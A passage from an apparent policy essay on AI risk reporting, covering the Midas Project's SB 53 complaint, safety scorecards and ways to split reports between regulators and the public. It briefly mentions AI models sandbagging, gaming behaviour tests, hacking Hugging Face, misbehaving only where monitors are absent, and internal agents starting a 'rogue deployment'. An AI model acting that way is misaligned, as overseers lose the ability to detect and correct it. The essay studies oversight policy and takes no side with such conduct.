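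The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The FTC didn't need a special AI law to issue the subpoenas. Its power over unfair or deceptive practices lets it compare what a company told the public with what the company's internal documents show.

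### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53 about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking that framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

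According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model with high cybersecurity risk deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so releasing the model without these safeguards would break the law.

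OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that its internal safety advisers agreed. But it called the framework's wording ambiguous, and said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

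The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

Anyone can read the framework and decide whether it makes autonomy a condition. To decide whether the model lacked autonomy, a reader would need the detailed test results and the advisers' reasoning. OpenAI had no duty to give these to its critics, but an attorney general could demand them.

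California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The complaint did get OpenAI to explain its interpretation and concede that its wording was unclear, which is more than most readers of a risk report achieve. But developers could also respond to the episode by promising less. Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston said SB 53 requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. Company lawyers will prefer vague promises if only specific ones lead to public accusations.

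### Scorecards and academic audits

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts grades developers on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The panel uses published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI led with a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. Meta and several Chinese developers received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than today's.

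The institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so a company could fairly object that the institute was unlikely to give it an A. The ranking is more informative than the grades, since the same experts judged all the companies by the same criteria. But the panel graded what companies had disclosed, so a careful company that publishes little can score worse than a careless one with well-written disclosures.

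Changes that the Index clearly caused are hard to find. OpenAI's overall grade rose from a C in July 2025 to a C+ in December, but that could easily reflect different reviewers or indicators. The July edition noted that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. It also noted that OpenAI did so after journalists had exposed restrictive terms in its agreements with departing staff, so the pressure came from a leak rather than the Index.

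Academic audits score more companies on narrower questions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gave Google DeepMind half marks for its promise to inform governments, judged twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. This is useful to legislators because it shows that companies could make much stronger commitments without inventing new practices.

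*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) compared 16 companies' published behaviour with promises they had made to the US government. The companies averaged about half the possible score, and most scored zero for protecting model weights. A zero meant the auditors found no public evidence of the practice. Some of those companies may have had strong security without disclosing it, and only someone with inside access could tell which.

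The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best record of how AI developers' disclosure has changed over time. It scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models' data, computing power, risks and use. The average score was 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. In the second round, the researchers invited companies to submit reports, and many disclosed facts they had never published. So direct requests from outsiders can get companies to disclose more, even when they are free to refuse.

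By December 2025 the average had fallen to 41. The researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies that disclose less, so the fall overstates how much developers cut back on disclosure. But the gains of 2024 were clearly not secure. Insurers, by contrast, must publish their SCR every year.

### Close readings

Individual commentators often examine a single document in more depth than any scorecard does. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website monitoring AI companies, reviewed the dangerous-capability tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that the companies reported that their models performed well, especially on biology and hacking, and then concluded that the models were safe without explaining why the results supported that conclusion.

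An outsider can find this kind of error without secret information. If a developer reports that its model beat human experts on a biology test and then rates the risk as low, the argument is missing a step. That step might be in an internal document, but the reader is right to ask for it.

Readers can also notice when a whole report is missing. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Safety researchers criticised the company publicly, and it published a model card in August. The criticism may have prompted this, but xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which gave it another reason to publish the card. Some of the best-known critics worked for OpenAI and Anthropic. They understood the subject and were right about the missing document, but they were also criticising a competitor.

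Mowshowitz's reviews fill another gap by comparing each report with previous ones and with those of other companies. A legislator's assistant can learn from one in an hour what might otherwise take a week. Researchers at AI companies read this kind of commentary, but its influence on the companies is hard to measure because a company that improves its next report rarely names the critic who prompted it.

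### What outside readers cannot do

Most of these limits exist because public readers lack information and power. METR came to doubt Anthropic's monitoring only because it had read the internal report. Outsiders usually have no report to read for models that a company uses only internally.

Companies can sometimes use subpoenas to demand information from their readers. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profit critics, including the Midas Project and Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism. A small organisation may need weeks to respond to such a subpoena and may have to spend a good part of its budget on lawyers.

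Outside readers also choose what to read. BETTER FINANCE and its partners reviewed only the ten largest life insurers in each country, and no outside reader had to review the rest. In AI, three American companies get most of the attention, partly because they publish the most. A developer that publishes two bland pages gives critics little to write about. A supervisor has to review the dull companies too, and keep reviewing them even after its staff lose interest.

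Evaluators' independence is another problem. Those who need access to unreleased models must stay on good terms with the companies that grant it, and some also depend on these companies for contracts or free computing power. Even an honest evaluator may therefore hesitate to publish harsh findings. Critics who take nothing from the companies can speak more freely but have less access.

Criticism may also reduce disclosure. Anthropic's long risk reports attract much more scrutiny than a short model card does, so another company might decide that a short card is safer. California's required summaries limit this only a little, because they can be brief. Companies would be less tempted to disclose little if critics judged them more harshly for withholding information than for admitting faults. The Index and the academic audits partly do this, because they give no credit for undisclosed practices.

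### Does publicity make a weak regulator stronger?

Publication may still help a small regulator by prompting better tips, such as those from employees who recognise a false claim. The AI Office has opened separate channels for the public, for people who work with AI developers and for companies that build products on their models. New York's attorney general publicised a similar portal for technology workers in September.

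Published statements can also serve as evidence. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to public safety. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the company's public statements and relies on "information and belief" for everything else. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes how the state contrasts OpenAI's safety statements with what happened to users. A state with no access to the company could therefore build part of its case from the company's website. This is one way publication raises the chance of getting caught in the earlier model of a company deciding whether to hide a weakness.

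But a regulator needs staff to investigate the tips it receives. Suppose it can carry out five investigations a year. If it receives only two good complaints, more public readers would help. If it already receives 50, another 50 would give it a better choice of cases, but it couldn't investigate any more of them, and its staff would spend more time sorting. NASA's analysts had the same difficulty with pilots' reports. DIGIT, which only recently got its first employee, could quickly reach the point where more complaints don't lead to more investigations.

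Publicity can also bring political support. The best example so far came last summer, when OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI did notify the EU under the AI Act, according to a Euractiv headline, so Benifei may have been objecting to the timing.

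The AI Office's powers would have begun on 2 August even without the incidents, because the law had already set that date. But the incidents seem to have influenced how the Office used those powers. Its requests covered, among other things, whether companies test their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

But politicians reacted far more to news of an incident than to any scorecard or careful reading of a risk report. California, New York and Illinois keep developers' incident reports confidential. If OpenAI and Anthropic had reported the summer's incidents only to those states, the regulators would have had the facts without the public pressure to act on them.

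## How could AI risk reporting be divided between regulator and public?

A legislator who wants a well-informed regulator, and a public able to press that regulator to act, can divide a developer's risk report between the two in at least six ways. AI researchers and companies have suggested versions of all six, and Anthropic and METR have already tried a few. The designs differ most in what happens to an awkward finding, so this section applies each one to the same invented finding.

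### A monitoring system with a gap

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework that automated monitors will check what its models do inside the company. On 1 March 2027 an engineer discovers that the monitors cover only 60% of the models' internal sessions. The other 40% run on research computers that nobody connected to the monitoring system. The developer's next risk report is due on 31 March, and connecting the remaining computers will take until 31 August.

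In tests, the monitors catch 95 of every 100 forbidden actions in the sessions they cover. If the models take forbidden actions equally often in monitored and unmonitored sessions, the monitors catch only 57 of every 100 overall. A model that could detect which computers were unmonitored might take forbidden actions only there, and the monitors would then catch none of them.

Readers can use the 60% figure to judge how far to trust the safeguard, so ideally it would reach everyone who could act on it. Almost nobody would ideally see the list of unmonitored computers, because an attacker or a misbehaving model could use it to decide where to go.

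### Two separate documents

Under the insurers' arrangement, the developer would write one report for the regulator and another for the public. On 31 March the regulator would receive the 60% figure, the list of computers and the repair plan. The public would read that automated monitors check internal use, and might never learn about the gap. No outside reviewer would be involved.

Kolt and colleagues propose a split for AI in which more groups would receive confidential information. Details of how a developer builds and deploys its models would go only to governments. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. This includes failures of a company's internal controls, so rivals would learn about the 60% before the public did and could check their own systems for the same mistake.

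Only developers that contribute information would receive any. Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith. They admit that their categories overlap. The list of unmonitored computers describes a safeguard, but it also shows how the company organises its research, so the developer could argue that only the government should have it.

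According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR makes a similar suggestion in a note, with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries as possible recipients. For the public document, Anthropic has proposed that the law require safety frameworks and system cards, which it argued could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was needed.

The main objection is political. TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) is a joint proposal by Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The two had disagreed about a California AI bill that the governor vetoed, but both fear that only AI companies, and perhaps a few senior officials, will know about systems that could change the world. They consider such an imbalance of power incompatible with republican government and argue that the public cannot deliberate about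 a technology if it does not know what companies are building.

Kolt and colleagues would presumably reply that some information is too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish. But their scheme needs a government body that can keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it and stay impartial. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop, and New York's new office has barely started.

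### AI has no solvency ratio

Separate confidential and public reports work better for insurers than for AI developers because an insurer's public report includes its SCR and own funds. A policyholder who never sees the ORSA can still see that the solvency ratio has fallen from 150% to 90%. If a developer puts its risk judgements in a confidential report, its public report contains only descriptions of procedures and no comparable figure.

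According to Cotra, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies' safety claims are also too imprecise to prove or disprove, so Cotra thinks the field needs much more evidence before auditors can verify much.

Monitoring coverage is hard to define, even though it seems like a figure every developer could publish. Suppose a developer's models run a million internal sessions a month. The 600,000 monitored sessions average one hour each, and the 400,000 unmonitored ones average three and a half. The monitors then cover 60% of sessions but only 30% of the models' working hours. A developer free to choose the measure would publish the 60%. Solvency II addresses this problem by prescribing how insurers calculate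 the SCR.

Even with a common definition, readers would be unsure what the coverage figure meant. Monitors could have full coverage and still detect nothing, and no law states how much coverage is enough. Coverage of 60% would therefore give readers a reason to worry without showing that the developer had broken a rule, whereas an insurer breaches a legal requirement if its capital falls below 100% of its SCR.

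Researchers have begun to propose standard indicators for narrower questions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report on the reasoning many models write out before they act, which monitors can read. They would disclose how natural that reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing, how well monitors detect problems and how much the reasoning helps monitors do so. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. If they did, readers could compare one safeguard across companies, much as they compare individual lines in insurers' tables, although no formula converts these indicators into a probability of catastrophe.

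Until one exists, the public needs some of the developer's reasoning as well as its figures. The remaining five designs are ways to give the public that reasoning or to have someone else check it.

### One document with marked redactions

Ball and Kokotajlo want developers to publish their safety cases, the arguments for why their models will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They want scientists and the public to be able to evaluate these arguments and suggest improvements. The safety cases would cover internal models, and companies could redact sensitive intellectual property. No official would have to approve the cases.

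In the example, the public could read on 31 March that monitors cover 60% of internal sessions, with the names of the other computers redacted. The regulator would receive the full text on the same day if the law required the developer to send it. This result is close to ideal, but it depends on the developer redacting sparingly. The developer could instead redact the whole paragraph to protect its security.

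Even then, a reader would know that the developer had hidden something about monitoring. With two separate documents, the public report can omit monitoring without leaving a visible gap. A suspicious reader can treat a redaction as bad news, as buyers do when Grossman's apple seller stays silent. But if a safety case has fifty legitimate redactions, that reader has little idea which one to worry about.

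The developer also has to write with its most hostile reader in mind, so its lawyers might replace "60%" with the vaguer "most sessions" in the regulator's copy too.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. They conclude that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable AI systems. Ball is one of the paper's many contributors, though contributors don't necessarily agree with all of it.

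### Published conclusions, confidential evidence

A developer could instead publish only its verdict and the outline of its argument. On 31 March the public might read that the risk from internal use had risen from "very low" in the previous report to "low", without learning what had got worse. The regulator would receive the evidence, including the 60% figure and the list.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a true conclusion can leave out. The company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible.

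METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". That wording would also have fitted a speedup of 1.3, and a legislator deciding how urgently to act would want to know whether the speedup was 1.3 or nearly 2.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as the company's reasons for not publishing everything. Anthropic's answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish their conclusions, their reasons and some of the evidence.

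Cotra objects to conclusions given without evidence, even when an independent evaluator draws them. If an evaluator assesses a company and reports only a general verdict, nobody can tell whether it did the work well, and the company can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Scientists outside the industry also lose the chance to contribute. Cotra values their judgement partly because a catastrophe could harm them, but they have much less to gain from rapid progress than company staff do.

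Brundage and colleagues accept more secrecy than Cotra does because they think many details are rightly confidential and need expert interpretation. But they don't ask the public to take the company's word for the conclusion.

### A reviewer who reads both versions

Under one proposal, an independent auditor writes a full report on the developer. The company's board, the relevant executives and in some cases a regulator receive all of it. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The company publishes a summary, which the auditor attests is fair. If the company and auditor disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator decides, or a standards body once one exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also favoured combining public disclosure with third-party evaluation.

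In the example, the reviewer would learn about the gap by 31 March. If the developer's draft summary said only that automated monitors check internal use, the reviewer would refuse to call it fair, because a reader would assume that the monitors cover nearly everything. The developer could then add the 60% figure or go to arbitration, so the public would probably learn the figure in May or June. Only the reviewer and the regulator would see the list. A regulator not entitled to the full report would have to wait for the summary, like everyone else.

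Reviews of this kind have already led to corrections. In May, after reviewing part of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along lines METR had described. METR published its original and updated reviews together and explained how they differed.

Access has grown since then. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis. It has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

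A reviewer without legal powers has to keep companies willing to take part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, is unusually open about this. Each company could have withdrawn without the public knowing any time before it approved the release of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

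Under those terms, the developer in the example could read a harsh draft in April and withdraw, and the public would not know that a review had begun.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisor.

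This is a strong criticism of voluntary review but a weaker one of review required by law. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company and make auditors disclose their financial ties. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as happens with accountants who audit American public companies.

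Even an independent reviewer may be unable to confirm the 60% figure. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, a reviewer can more easily confirm that the public summary matches the full report than that the full report is correct.

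Secrets can also leak from each reviewer. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers nevertheless stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident.

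### Full publication after a delay

A developer could send the whole report to the regulator immediately and publish it later. With a fixed delay of one year, the public would read about the gap on 31 March 2028, seven months after the developer had closed it. Publishing the list of computers would do little harm by then, because every computer on it would have a monitor.

The law could instead require publication within, for instance, 30 days of the repair. The public would then learn about the gap by 30 September 2027. This rule needs a final deadline, or a developer could keep a weakness secret by never fixing it. Solvency II sets similar deadlines for breaches of capital requirements. If the developer still had a gap after a year, it could publish the figure and continue to withhold the list.

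For example, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that some of its models had been missing bioweapon filters, after it had fixed the problem. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models and generated around 133 million exchanges.

Some AI safety researchers have suggested delayed disclosure for models that companies use only internally. Because these models have no release date, the delay would start when a model crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities. A substantial delay would give the company time to work out what it could safely disclose, and competitors would learn less of value. But developers' current thresholds are too coarse for this to work well, and the right ones are hard to choose in advance.

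The public can use a delayed report to judge the regulator, though not to protect itself while the gap is open. If officials knew about the 60% in March and did nothing until August, voters would find out, and officials who expect this have a reason to act sooner. But a company that expects publication within months may still write cautiously. Even "full" publication would probably need some redactions, because some details stay dangerous after the gap is closed.

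### The regulator publishes its own findings

A regulator could read the company's report, investigate and publish its own findings instead of the report. The public would then get an account that the company's lawyers had not written. In the example, officials would receive the report on 31 March, inspect the monitoring in May and perhaps publish their findings in July. They could name the developer, give the 60% figure and order the developer to close the gap by 31 August.

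Solvency II already does something similar by requiring insurers to publish the supervisor's reasons for a capital add-on. But developers may confide less in a regulator that names them. Publication also depends on officials who may not want to reveal that they missed the gap the year before.

Publishing information without naming the company would reassure companies more. Ball and Kokotajlo suggest that when a developer first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan, the US government's AI Safety Institute could inform the public without identifying the developer or explaining how it achieved the capability. Kolt and colleagues would remove names from some reports before sharing them with other developers and experts, while the government kept the full versions. They warn that readers may still recognise a company from the tests it ran.

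Aggregate figures can also hide the one company that needs attention. Suppose five developers monitor 60%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 95% of their internal sessions. The average is 87%, which sounds fairly good. The regulator could publish the lowest figure as well, but with five companies, journalists and employees would soon try to work out whose it was.

METR's Frontier Risk Report is the closest trial of this design so far, although METR is not a regulator. METR first wrote a private report for each of the four companies and then a public one about the industry. The companies decided which of their private information METR could use but had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

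Four competing companies helped METR reach this alarming conclusion, but legislators and customers cannot use it to identify the company with the weakest safeguards or choose a safer one. A regulator with legal powers could at least prevent companies from leaving without disclosing it.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are judgements based on theory and evidence about candor from other industries and on the few trials with AI companies. They assume the regulator always receives the full report.

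| Design | Candor | Accountability | Safety of sensitive detail | Cost | What it needs from the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two documents | Fairly high | Low without standard figures | High | Moderate | Enough experts to read the full report and act on it |
| Marked redactions | Lower, because the company writes for everyone | High if redactions are few | Depends on careful redaction | Low | Strict rules on redaction, and spot checks |
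| Published conclusions | Fairly high | Low, because readers can't test the verdict | High | Low | Enough experts to test the evidence |
| Independent reviewer | Fairly high | Fairly high if the company can't dismiss the reviewer | Moderate, because more people hold secrets | High | Accreditation of reviewers, and a rule against silent exit |
| Publication after a delay | Moderate, and lower if the delay is short | High but late | Fairly high after repairs | Low | Action during the delay, and a firm final deadline |
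| Regulator's findings, with names | Moderate to low | High if officials are willing to publish | High | High | Inspectors, legal powers and independence |
| Regulator's findings, in aggregate | Fairly high | Low for any one company | High, though readers may guess names | Moderate | Comparable data from every developer |

The designs that cost companies the least can still be expensive for the state. If a developer writes separate documents for the regulator and the public, or publishes only its conclusions, the regulator is the only outsider who can notice that 60% is too low. If the regulator has one employee, that person has to read every developer's report closely enough to find the figure. Publishing a redacted report or using independent reviewers gives other people a chance to notice it. Those designs therefore suit a small regulator better, provided that someone can overrule the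 developer when it hides too much.

Legislators can also combine designs. The developer could publish the 60% figure in March, using a standard definition, and publish the full account of the gap after the repair. In between, an accredited reviewer could check that the public version was fair. Insurance rules already do part of this, because the law prescribes insurers' main figures, and from 2027 most insurers will need an audit of their published balance sheet. For AI, someone would first have to decide whether the standard definition should count sessions or hours.
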